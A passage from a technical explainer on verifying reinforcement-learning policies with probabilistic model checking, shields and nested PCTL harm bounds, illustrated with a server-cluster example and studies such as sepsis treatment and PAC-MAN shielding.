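MOSAIC must then determine which action the network chooses in each box. It adds a final layer whose output is negative exactly when the network chooses a particular action, such as a push to the left, and calculates upper and lower bounds on that output over the whole box. Testing only sample points could miss places between them where the network acts differently. If the upper bound is below zero, the network pushes left everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is above zero, it never does. If zero lies between the bounds, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation for each half.

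This produces smaller boxes in which the network always takes the same action. Each smaller box becomes a choice in the abstract MDP. The choice represents uncertainty about the pendulum's exact position, since the position determines the network's action. For each choice, the program considers the action being applied once (probability 0.8) or twice (probability 0.2), and for each case it computes a box that encloses every position the pendulum could reach. These boxes are the possible next states. The program repeats this for T steps and counts a box as failed if any point in it is a failure.

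The usual recursion then gives Pmax for the abstract MDP. Bacci and Parker prove that, from every starting position in a box, the real probability of failure within T steps is at most the box's Pmax.

Suppose the network pushes right in one half of a box and left in the other. From the first half, a double push leads to a box that contains a failure, and everything else is safe. Pushing right has a failure probability of 0.2 and pushing left has 0, so the whole box gets a bound of 0.2. Splitting the box lowers the bound to 0 for the second half. MOSAIC refines its results by splitting the starting boxes whose bounds are too high.

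Bacci and Parker tested the method on the pendulum and on a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables. Both networks had three layers of 64 neurons. With a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum's abstract MDP had up to about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the cart's had about 75,000. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The bound was exactly zero for part of the pendulum's starting region and close to zero for large parts of the cart's.

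Seven steps is very short when a training run could last up to 1,000. The number of boxes grows with every step. The enclosing boxes are also slightly too large, and because each one is the starting point for the next, the bound tends to loosen as T increases.

### Running the network in every state it reaches

If the environment already has finitely many states, the boxes are unnecessary. COOL-MC, a tool that uses Storm, can build the induced chain by running the network directly. It starts at the initial state, gets the network's action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. For the server cluster, COOL-MC would run the network at most twice, once in Normal and once in Degraded. Storm can then check any PCTL formula on the chain.

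*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies COOL-MC to a model of intensive care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is built from about 17,000 patient records and has 717 states and 25 actions. Each action pairs one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The network's input is 47 measurements, such as age and blood values, instead of the state's number.

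The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm. It then trained for another 25,000 episodes, during which a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The results for death, as the complement of survival, are:

| Policy | Probability of death |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.1249 |
| Trained network | 0.1249 |
| Worst possible | 0.367 |

This network would therefore meet a bound of 0.13, but some other policies would not, and no policy could meet a bound of 0.12. The queries don't limit the number of steps. Each course of treatment in the model ends in survival or death, so the result covers one whole course, however long it takes, as with a robot's mission.

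The induced chain has the same 717 states as the full MDP, but 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821. The reduction should be larger in models where the policy avoids most states. This study does not test that, because the full MDP was small enough to check directly.

Gross also removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the probability of survival. The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours was by far the most important input. The network may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This strategy is optimal in the model, whose data date from 2001 to 2012, but it could fail in a hospital with different dosing habits. The survival probability alone does not reveal this problem. Gross stresses that the model is a benchmark for algorithms and should not guide medical practice.

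### Networks written by a language model

Model checking depends only on how a network behaves, so the origin of its weights does not matter. In weight-space programming, a large language model writes a network's weights directly as numbers, without training the network. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave language models a PRISM model, a PCTL formula and the shape of a network, and used COOL-MC to check the weights they wrote.

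This is possible because small networks can express exact rules. Let relu(x) be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the function that each neuron in these networks applies. For a whole number s, the expression

relu(s − c + 1) − relu(s − c)

is 1 if s is at least c, and 0 otherwise. In the PRISM file for the server cluster, s is 0 in Normal and 1 in Degraded. With c = 1, two neurons therefore detect that the cluster has degraded, and a large weight from them to the output for "recover" makes the network choose recovery there.

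Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three environments, with three runs for each combination. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability on the first attempt, before any feedback from the model checker. However, the environments had at most 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two layers of 32 neurons. Even at this size, 40 of the 95 answers in the whole study had a weight matrix or network of the wrong shape, usually because the language model had miscounted the rows.

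A further test involved a taxi that must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel:

P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ]

In one run, the first network satisfied the formula although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of the network's wrong choices. This raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored it. The share of optimal choices is a poor guide because it gives every state equal weight, even though an error on the taxi's normal route can repeat on every journey and an error in a state it never reaches is harmless.

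Gross also took six networks written for two jobs and checked them on a three-job version. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Checking the original formula could not have revealed this difference, because the formula places no condition on what happens after the second job. A harm threshold likewise places no condition on what happens after step T.

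### Risk values and thresholds

Checking a policy can show that it is too dangerous but does not make it safer. A shield changes what the agent can do. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is too risky.

Early shields were designed to rule out harm completely. That is impossible in the server cluster, where every action can eventually lead to harm. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore rate each action by the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking it. With a look-ahead of T steps, including the action itself, this is

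risk(s, a, T) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × Pmin(s′, T−1)

For recovery in Degraded with T = 3, this is the standard policy's 0.0219, since that policy is the safest one. For pressing on it is

0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 = 0.0502

The values for all four actions are:

| State | Action | Risk within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | careful | 0.000414 |
| Normal | fast | 0.00127 |
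| Degraded | recover | 0.0219 |
| Degraded | press on | 0.0502 |

A shield with an absolute threshold λ blocks every action with a risk above λ. With λ = 0.03, the shield blocks pressing on and permits the rest. With λ = 0.01, it blocks both actions in Degraded, so the agent has no permitted action there.

A relative threshold avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. Jansen and colleagues permit an action if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk available. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, as in the sepsis training, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.4, an action may have up to 2.5 times the lowest risk. This blocks fast maintenance, which has 3.1 times the risk of careful work, but permits pressing on, which has 2.3 times the risk of recovery. Yet pressing on adds 0.028 to the probability of harm, while fast maintenance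 adds less than 0.001. Limiting the difference in risk instead of the ratio would be more sensible, because it could block pressing on and permit fast maintenance.

Jansen and colleagues tested a relative shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation and used Storm with a horizon of ten steps. They kept the horizon finite partly because errors in a learned model accumulate as it grows. The shares of games won during 300 training games were:

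| Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The mazes also grew with the number of ghosts, so the rows do not isolate the effect of adding ghosts. Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and four ghosts to the short look-ahead. Several ghosts can encircle the player, who may already be unable to escape ten steps before capture.

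More recent tools make shields easier to use. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that computes the risks from a PRISM model and a query such as

Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]

and adds the shield to standard training software. If no action meets the threshold, its pre-shield permits the least risky one, so the agent never gets stuck but may exceed the threshold.

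In one experiment, Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross a grid beside lava, where it slides north or south on slippery tiles with probability 0.1. They trained it without a shield and with shields using thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, averaging five runs for each setting. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. The shield's query had no horizon, so the experiment does not show how the length of the look-ahead affects the result.

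### A limit on each action and harm over the whole run

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. This is true of each action's calculated risk, as long as some action meets the threshold. The probability of harm over the whole run can still exceed the threshold.

Suppose the server cluster has a shield with a three-step look-ahead and an absolute threshold of 0.03. It blocks pressing on but always permits fast maintenance. If an agent always works fast in Normal and recovers in Degraded, every action passes the check, but the probability of harm within 100 steps is 0.097, more than three times the threshold. This happens because each check covers only the next three steps and doesn't count the risks the agent has already taken.

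A longer look-ahead does not fully solve the problem, because the probability of harm can also exceed the threshold within a single window. With a threshold of 0.0015, both actions in Normal pass. Neither action in Degraded passes, so this example assumes that the shield falls back on recovery there. An agent that works fast at every step then exceeds the threshold, with a 0.00203 probability of harm within three steps. The shield calculates a risk of 0.00127 for fast maintenance, which is correct only if the agent works carefully afterwards. When the agent works fast again at the second step, the shield again calculates the risk as if all later work will be careful.

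Jansen and colleagues recognize this weakness and suggest calculating each risk as if all later choices were the worst possible. In Normal, the risks are then the values from the Pmax calculation, 0.002975 for careful maintenance and 0.004875 for fast. If the first step is careful, the probability of harm within three steps stays below 0.003 whatever the agent does next. But a threshold of 0.001 would block both actions, even though the standard policy's risk is well below it.

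Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit for the whole run. If an absolute shield has threshold λ, the starting state is safe and the agent never gets stuck, the probability of harm within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

This formula does not depend on the length of the look-ahead. For λ = 0.03 and 100 steps, the limit is 0.952, almost ten times the actual maximum of 0.097. To guarantee a limit of 0.01 over 100 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0001, and the shield would then block every action in the cluster, including careful maintenance.

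It is usually better to compute Pmax directly, treating the blocked actions as if the operator had disabled them. If the bound is 0.05 within 100 steps, a shield that blocks only the action of pressing on does not meet it, but one that also blocks fast maintenance reduces Pmax to 0.0211. Requiring the same limit from every state the system reaches takes a nested formula.

### Shields with a guarantee for the whole run

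A shield that always blocks an action in a given state can be stricter than necessary. Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the bound and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do both when the bound is strictly between 0 and 1.

In their counterexample, the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the bound on the probability of harm is 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one state meets the bound exactly, so the shield should not interfere. A policy that takes it in both causes harm with probability 1, so the shield has to intervene in at least one state. But each run reaches only one of the two states, so the shield has no information about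 what the agent would have done in the other.

With a bound of 0 this conflict disappears, because no harmful action is acceptable in either state. Pranger and Könighofer used this bound in a second experiment, in which the agent has to avoid an opponent. They assumed the opponent would always make the move that was worst for the agent. The shielded agent consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent was still losing at the end of training.

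For other bounds, Heck and colleagues define two compromises. An optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all paths that did not occur, and a pessimistic shield as if it would have acted as dangerously as possible. They define both for harm without a time horizon, but the method also works with a horizon if the state includes the number of steps left.

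Suppose the bound for the cluster is 0.0008 within three steps. The safest policy uses 0.000414 of this, leaving 0.000386 to spare. The agent works carefully in Normal but wants to press on whenever the cluster degrades. This matters in two cases:

| When the cluster degrades | Extra harm from pressing on |
|---|---|
| at step 1 | 0.01 × (0.05 − 0.0216) = 0.000284 |
| at step 2 | 0.0099 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.000297 |

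Each amount fits within the spare 0.000386, so the optimistic shield permits pressing on in both cases. Together they raise the probability of harm to 0.000995, which breaks the bound. The pessimistic shield forbids pressing on in either case. It always keeps to the bound, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments, pessimistic shields permitted no more than the strictest shields did.

A better shield decides in advance which case may use the spare risk. If it permits pressing on only after the cluster degrades at step 1, the probability of harm is 0.000698 and the bound holds. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of the agent's behaviour. They start by permitting only the safest actions, then add the agent's logged choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst case stays within the bound. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log, because the case that comes first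 uses up the spare risk.

The shield can also learn while the agent is working, but it must wait until a run ends before permitting anything new. If it granted permission immediately, it would do so both for an agent that degraded at step 1 and for one that degraded at step 2. Each request would seem acceptable by itself, but the overall probability would again be 0.000995. The method's main drawback is that a permissive shield may need a very large log, because it treats every history separately.

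### When the agent misjudges its state

These shields look up the permitted actions for the current state, so an agent that misjudges its state can receive the wrong list. One response, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), is to combine the agent's policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, instead of accepting or rejecting each action. This also makes the shield easier to combine with network training.

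Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single estimate with a set of possible states. It needs calibration data, which here are images with known positions that the network did not see in training. A common version chooses a cut-off that the network's probability for the true position exceeds in about 95% of these images. For a new image, the set contains every position whose probability exceeds the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true position with a probability of at least 95%.

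The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. For example, the earlier agent cannot tell Normal from Degraded and chooses between the "continuous" and "stop-and-fix" settings. With a threshold of 0.03, both settings are acceptable in Normal. In Degraded, where "continuous" means continuing to operate, only stop-and-fix is acceptable. If the set contains both states, the shield permits only stop-and-fix.

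In the simulated taxiing study, Scarbro and colleagues used a look-ahead of five steps, thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. The robot got stuck more often at higher coverage because the larger sets of positions more often left no steering command acceptable for every position. At 95%, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relied on a single estimate.

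The coverage applies to each image separately. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 images produces a set that misses the robot's true position would be 79% with 95% coverage and 14% with 99.5% coverage. Shielding also changes where the robot goes, so its images may no longer resemble the calibration data. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shield on and recalibrating, but leave this to future work. Their limit for a whole run assumes perfect perception, and even then it would be 0.96 after 30 steps with a threshold of 0.1. For the robot with imperfect perception, they used PRISM to compute the probability of failure under the worst actions the shield permits, with error rates measured on test images.

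## Bounds that must hold from every reachable state

A shield assesses the risk again in each state the agent reaches, whereas the harm threshold P≤p [ F≤T harm ] applies only to the starting state. PCTL has been able to express a stronger requirement since its beginnings, because one probability bound can contain another:

P≥1 [ G P≤p [ F≤T harm ] ]

The outer operator G has no horizon. The formula means that, with probability 1, the system visits only states from which the probability of harm within the next T steps is at most p.

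Under the standard policy, with T = 3 and p = 0.001, the server cluster meets the plain threshold, since its probability of harm from Normal is 0.000414. But the cluster can degrade, and the probability of harm within three steps from Degraded is 0.0219, so it fails the nested threshold.

The nested formula also fails for a less interesting reason. Harm itself is a reachable state, and from there the probability of harm is 1. For any p below 1, the formula as written therefore means that harm never occurs at all. A usable version has to exempt the harm state:

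P≥1 [ G ( harm ∨ P≤p [ F≤T harm ] ) ]

where ∨ means "or". The cluster satisfies this version for p = 0.022 but not for p = 0.001. A bound "from every reachable state" below always means this version.

*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) proves that a formula requiring a condition to hold always, with probability 1, is true exactly when every reachable state satisfies that condition. If some reachable state violates it, a finite path leads there, and every such path has a probability above zero.

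### Taking over halfway through a run

An operator who starts the cluster in Normal knows from the plain threshold that the risk over the first three steps is at most 0.001. A second operator, who takes over at step 2 and finds the cluster in Degraded, has no such assurance, and the risk over the next three steps is now 0.0219. The plain threshold includes this case but weights it by its probability, which is small. A bound from every reachable state would limit the second operator's risk whatever state the cluster was in.

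If the second operator takes over much later and knows only that no harm has occurred, the cluster is in Degraded with probability 0.011, and the risk over the next three steps is about 0.00065. That is still below 0.001, but the plain threshold does not guarantee it. In a system that wears out, the average risk could be far higher by then.

The nested bound also catches harm that a policy delays until just after the horizon. In the earlier example with state S, a plain threshold with T = 1 and p = 0.15 accepts action b, which can cause harm only at the second step. The nested bound rejects b, because b leads to a state in which the risk over the next step is 0.3.

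### What one bound implies about the other

A bound q from every reachable state limits the risk over a run of any length. Divide the run into k windows of T steps each. If no harm has occurred when a window begins, the system is in a reachable, unharmed state, so it gets through the window with probability at least 1 − q. It gets through all k windows with probability at least (1 − q)ᵏ, and the probability of harm within k × T steps is therefore at most

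1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For the cluster, q = 0.0219. Over 16 windows of three steps, the formula gives an upper bound of about 30% on the risk of harm. The true probability of harm within 48 steps is 1.0% from Normal and 3.1% from Degraded. The bound is loose because the formula assumes that every window begins in Degraded, but the cluster spends only about one step in a hundred there. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over 48 steps with this formula, q would have to be no more than about 0.0006, and the three-step risk from Degraded is 35 times that.

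In the other direction, a plain threshold limits how often the system gets into trouble. Call the probability of harm from a state over the next m steps its residual risk. Suppose the system enters a state with a residual risk of at least r, at a time when at least m of the T steps remain. Harm then follows within the horizon with probability at least r. If e is the probability of entering such a state in time, the probability of harm within T steps is at least e × r. It is also at most p, so

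e ≤ p / r

In the Degraded state, the residual risk over one step is 0.02. With p = 0.001 and T = 3, the cluster can degrade within the first two steps with probability at most 0.001 / 0.02, or 5%, and the actual probability is 1.99%. At a horizon of 100 steps, the probability of harm is 0.0211, and dividing by 0.02 gives a limit above 1, which doesn't constrain the probability of degrading.

The condition that at least m steps remain is essential, because the plain threshold does not count harm after step T.

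### A limit on entering high-risk states

Many systems have no hope of meeting a strict bound in every state, because something can always go wrong and the risk is higher once it has. A compromise is to limit the probability of entering a high-risk state:

P≤b [ F≤H ¬P≤r [ F≤T harm ] ]

The inner part, ¬P≤r [ F≤T harm ], is true in states where the probability of harm within the next T steps is above r. The whole formula requires the probability of reaching such a state within H steps to be at most b. It covers H + T steps because the inner window of T steps can start as late as step H.

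| Requirement for the cluster | Result |
|---|---|
| The three-step risk at the start is at most 0.001 | true, it is 0.000414 |
| The probability of entering, within 10 steps, a state with a three-step risk above 0.001 is at most 0.1 | true, it is 0.0956 |
| The three-step risk is at most 0.001 in every reachable, unharmed state | false, it is 0.0219 in Degraded |

This form needs two probabilities and two horizons, and the result can jump when r changes slightly. With r = 0.0219, Degraded counts as a high-risk state, and the cluster enters a high-risk state within 100 steps with probability 0.63. With r = 0.022, only Harm counts, and the probability falls to 0.021. An error of half a percent in an estimated transition probability could have the same effect. A small error can also change a plain threshold from true to false, but the underlying probability changes only slightly.

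### Sudden harm and finer models

Unlike plain thresholds, bounds on residual risk penalize a dangerous state even in runs that recover from it, so they can favour a system whose accidents come without warning.

Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, give an example with two routes. The first causes harm with probability 1/4, but half of its runs pass through a state where the probability of harm is 1/2. The second leads directly to harm with probability 1/3. Their formula requires a probability of at least 7/12 that the system never enters a state from which its chance of avoiding harm is below 7/12. The first route avoids such states in only half of its runs, so it fails. The second avoids them in two thirds of its runs, so it passes, although it is more likely to cause harm.

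The same can happen with a bound that must hold from every reachable state. Suppose a second cluster never degrades but fails outright with probability 0.0003 at each step. Its three-step risk from its only unharmed state is 0.0009, so it meets the bound of 0.001 that the original cluster violates. Over a thousand steps, however, its probability of harm is 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the original.

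The result also depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose an engineer finds out why some recovery attempts end in harm and splits Degraded into two states, one where a hidden fault makes the next attempt certain to end in harm and one where the attempt is safe. The probability of harm from Normal is still 0.000414, because the cluster itself hasn't changed. But one reachable state now has a residual risk of 1, so no bound below 1 holds everywhere. Better knowledge of the causes of harm makes the nested bound harder to meet, so a specification that uses one should state which facts the model's states record. A sensible choice is the facts that an operator could observe.

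### Checking nested bounds

For a fixed policy, checking the nested formula takes little more computation than checking the plain one, because the recursion over remaining steps already produces the risk for every state. The model checker then marks the states whose risk exceeds the bound and searches the graph to determine whether the system can reach any of them.

By default, though, PRISM reports only the result for the starting state. Filters, which the warehouse study used to select a starting situation, can also combine the results for many states:

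```
filter(forall, P<=0.001 [ F<=3 "harm" ], !"harm")
filter(max, P=? [ F<=3 "harm" ], !"harm")
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so both lines cover every reachable state except Harm. The first returns "false", and the second returns 0.021908, the smallest bound that would hold. The argmax filter finds the states with the highest risk, although rounding errors can make it miss one of several tied states.

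Older versions of PRISM checked a true-or-false property in all states, and the change can mislead anyone who reuses an old file. If Degraded has the label "degraded", the line

```
"degraded" => P<=0.001 [ F<=3 "harm" ]
```

once meant that the bound holds whenever the cluster is degraded, which is false. Current versions evaluate it only in Normal. The cluster is not degraded there, so the condition before the arrow is false and PRISM returns "true". A forall filter restores the old meaning.

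PRISM also accepts the nested formula directly. If the user writes it in the form A [ G "inv" ], where A means "on all paths", and the property is false, PRISM returns a path to a violating state. In the cluster, the shortest such path goes from Normal to Degraded. PRISM does not allow nested probability bounds for timed automata.

In an MDP, a probability bound must hold under every policy, and in a nested formula this requirement applies separately at each level. The inner bound holds in a state if no policy exceeds it from there, regardless of which policy led to that state. For the cluster with all its actions, the highest three-step risk from Degraded is 0.0524, so this is the smallest bound that holds from every reachable state under every policy.

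The choice between ¬P≤r and P>r matters in the compromise formula because the two differ in an MDP. With r = 0.03, a degraded cluster satisfies ¬P≤r, because pressing on exceeds the limit, but not P>r, because recovery stays within it. The highest probability of entering a high-risk state within 10 steps is 0.40 with ¬P≤r and 0.021 with P>r, which counts only Harm itself as high-risk. Using the shorter P>r would underestimate this probability almost twentyfold.

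According to its documentation, the software library MASA instead fixes a policy first and then evaluates every part of the formula on the resulting Markov chain, so all the bounds refer to the same policy. Every temporal operator in MASA has a finite horizon, so it cannot express "always" without a limit, but it can require the inner bound to hold throughout the first H steps. Like PRISM, it calculates the probability for each state, and it also keeps the values for all shorter horizons.

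If the model is unknown or too large, MASA estimates the probabilities by simulation. Confirming a bound of 0.001 takes 2,995 harm-free runs from a single state, and a nested bound needs such evidence for each state the system visits. MASA's documentation defines "always, with probability at least p" as the negation of "a violation, with probability at least 1 − p". This is slightly stricter than the usual meaning, because it rejects a policy that meets the bound exactly.

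### Finding one policy for the whole formula

The checks above determine whether every policy, or one given policy, meets the requirement. A designer usually wants to find a policy that does, which is the synthesis problem. Synthesis differs from checking because a single policy has to satisfy all parts of the formula together.

Suppose the operator requires that a degraded cluster return to Normal in one step with probability at least 0.95 and come to harm in that step with probability at most 0.02. Pressing on meets only the first requirement, and recovery meets only the second. No policy meets both, even one that chooses between the actions at random.

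*Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) points out that when bounds are nested, an algorithm examining an inner bound cannot yet determine whether that bound will hold, because the answer depends on decisions the algorithm makes later.

Bordais and colleagues give two small examples to show that a policy may need memory and randomness. In the first, action a leaves a state with probability 1/2 and action b leaves it with probability 1/4. The formula requires, at every visit, that the system leaves within two steps with probability exactly 5/8, and that its chance of leaving at the next step is not strictly between 1/4 and 1/2. The second condition rules out a random choice between a and b. Using a twice gives 3/4 and using b twice gives 7/16, but using each once gives 5/8 in either order. The policy therefore has to alternate, so it must remember its last action.

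The second example reduces to the condition that, at every step, the probability of choosing a now times the probability of choosing b next is at least 1/4. A policy without randomness would have to choose a now and b next, but at the next step the same condition would require it to choose a. Choosing between a and b by tossing a fair coin at every step works, because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The answer can be much simpler for a single harm bound. In the server cluster, the standard policy has the lowest three-step risk in both Normal and Degraded, and every policy can lead to Degraded. Some policy can therefore meet the bound p from every reachable state exactly when p is at least 0.0219.

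### Questions no program can settle

No algorithm solves the synthesis problem for every PCTL formula when policies may use their whole history, as Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006). Their proof encodes the steps of a simple computer with counters as a formula, so that finding a policy amounts to finding a certain kind of endless computation. The problem is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. If a program stops, running it will eventually confirm that, but no search is guaranteed to confirm either that a policy exists or that none does.

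The proof needs only one kind of bound other than 0 and 1. Brázdil and colleagues use "with probability exactly 5/8", but any number strictly between 0 and 1 would do. The fragment without such bounds is decidable in exponential time. If policies may depend only on the current state, a program can also always determine whether a suitable one exists, though it may take very long.

A finite horizon also makes a large difference to whether synthesis is decidable. Bordais and colleagues study formulas that can also compare probabilities, such as one requiring a good outcome within five steps to be at least twice as likely as a bad one within ten. If every operator has a finite horizon, synthesis is decidable even for policies with memory and randomness. If such a formula must hold from every reachable state, synthesis remains decidable for policies without randomness but not for policies in general.

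For the simpler formulas of this kind, which have no nesting inside the "always" and no strict inequalities, a program can confirm that no policy exists, but it may search forever when one does. In the coin-tossing example, the search starts with all choices that satisfy the formula once and repeatedly removes those that leave no acceptable continuation. The highest probability it allows for b at the next step falls from 1 to 3/4, then 2/3, then 5/8. This maximum approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, and the program cannot determine at any step whether any choices will remain in the end.

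It may even be unclear whether any system could satisfy a formula. Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues, in *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL*, discuss a formula that, applied to harm, reads

P>0 [ G ( ¬harm ∧ P>0 [ F harm ] ) ]

It means the system has some chance of avoiding harm forever even though harm always remains possible. No model with finitely many states satisfies it. In such a model, the chance of eventual harm cannot fall below some fixed minimum while harm remains possible, so harm is certain in the long run, as in the server cluster. A model with infinitely many states can satisfy it if the danger shrinks fast enough. With a risk of 1/4 at the first step, 1/16 at the second, 1/64 at the third and so on, the system avoids harm forever with probability 0.69.

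Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues conjectured that a program could decide whether a PCTL formula has a model. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) refutes the conjecture, even when only finite models count. No general test can therefore determine whether a set of nested requirements contradicts itself. This is rarely a practical obstacle for a short harm specification, because a single small model that satisfies it proves it consistent.

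### From a global formula to local checks

Ohlmann and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by restricting the logic. They start from safe PCTL, a part of the logic that expresses only safety properties. Within it they define Continuing PCTL (CPCTL), which still allows nested bounds but has no "or" and no "next". Its main operator is the weak until, A W B, which means that A holds until B becomes true, or forever if B never does. (Their overview table lists synthesis for full PCTL with history-dependent random policies as "unknown", but their own introduction calls it undecidable, which agrees with the proof from 2006.)

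Ohlmann and colleagues' method labels each state of the MDP with a claim about whether each bound in the formula holds there, and with a claimed probability that the system will satisfy each path condition from there. When the policy chooses an action, it also chooses the claims for each possible next state. The claims must pass two kinds of local check. Within a state, they must agree with one another, so if P≥0.98 is claimed to hold, the claimed probability must be at least 0.98. Between states, a claimed probability must not exceed the average of the claimed probabilities for the next states, unless the system has already reached its goal. They prove that if these checks succeed in every state the policy can reach, all the claims are true, including the one for the whole formula.

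To see this in the server cluster, suppose the cluster shuts down safely after three steps, and the formula requires it to get there unharmed with probability at least 0.999. The claim in Normal at the start is 0.999. After one careful step, the policy claims 0.9998 if the cluster is in Normal and 0.9784 if it is in Degraded. The average is

0.99 × 0.9998 + 0.01 × 0.9784 = 0.999586

so the first claim passes. If the formula also demanded at least 0.98 in Degraded, the claim of 0.9784 would be too low. Raising it to 0.98 would only move the problem to the next step, because no action in Degraded leads to claims with so high an average.

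The algorithm, CPCTL-VI, builds such claims backwards, starting with claims that some policy can satisfy with certainty and repeatedly deriving new ones for the preceding states. It has to store several combinations of probabilities for each state, because raising one probability may lower another. Each combination comes with a policy that achieves it, so any policy the algorithm returns is correct. If some policy can exceed every bound in the formula by a small margin, the algorithm finds a suitable policy after finitely many rounds. If no policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm has no rule for stopping.

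CPCTL also has no step bounds. In the original server cluster, harm is certain to occur eventually, so any CPCTL limit below 1 on its probability would fail. The logic suits tasks with a natural end, such as the three-step contract above or a robot's journey.

Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on such a journey. A robot crosses a grid of 7 × 7 squares with a wall down the middle, unsafe edges and a goal at the top. It slips at random, moderately on the right and most severely near the left edge. The algorithm maximizes the probability that the robot never enters a square where its chance of avoiding the unsafe edges on the way to the goal is below 0.6. The best policy takes the right-hand corridor and tries to stay in the fifth column. In a second grid of 9 × 10 squares, the wall has a gap, and the robot keeps close to the wall on the right or moves towards that side when it slips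 away.

In the first grid, the right-hand route is less likely than the left-hand route to enter a high-risk square but more likely overall to reach an unsafe edge. Ohlmann and colleagues do not state how much more likely, so a designer cannot tell from the experiment how much risk avoiding high-risk squares adds. A plain harm threshold alongside the nested one would limit that added risk.

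## Harm bounds in guaranteed-safe AI and the error of the world model

A nested bound covers more states than a plain one, but both are claims about a model of the world. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would make such claims a condition for using powerful AI systems, so the safety of using those systems would depend partly on how accurate the model is.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification must express society's criteria for acceptable risk. The world model must include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should overestimate those effects where feasible. A model checker can serve as the verifier, but it cannot determine whether the world model is complete.

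They consider testing alone too weak for this purpose. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only in the same conditions. Once human drivers are used to such cars, they might drive more aggressively around them, and the result might no longer apply.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, a trained black-box simulator is level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3. For verifiers, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10, the highest. The rankings are separate, so a level 9 verifier can produce a sound bound for a level 1 world model that nobody understands.

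### The harm threshold as a safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one language for specifications, and their appendix gives a general definition. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system meets the definition if the result lies in a permissible set.

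Bounded reachability fits this definition if we set

ψ(π, m) = the probability that policy π reaches harm within T steps in model m

and permit every value from 0 to p. For the server cluster under the standard policy, with T = 3, ψ is 0.000414, so the system qualifies for p = 0.001. The definition has no separate place for the label, the starting state or the horizon, so ψ has to fix all three. If the world model returns several distributions for the same action, ψ can take the highest probability of harm that any of them allows.

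The definition evaluates one policy at a time, as a check of the induced chain does, whereas a bound on Pmax covers every policy.

Specifications in this framework must have a limited range, which rules out a score that can rise forever. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, which reduces the pressure to optimize further. A harm threshold allows this because once the probability of harm is below p, the agent gains nothing under the formula by reducing it further.

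### Harm compared with doing nothing

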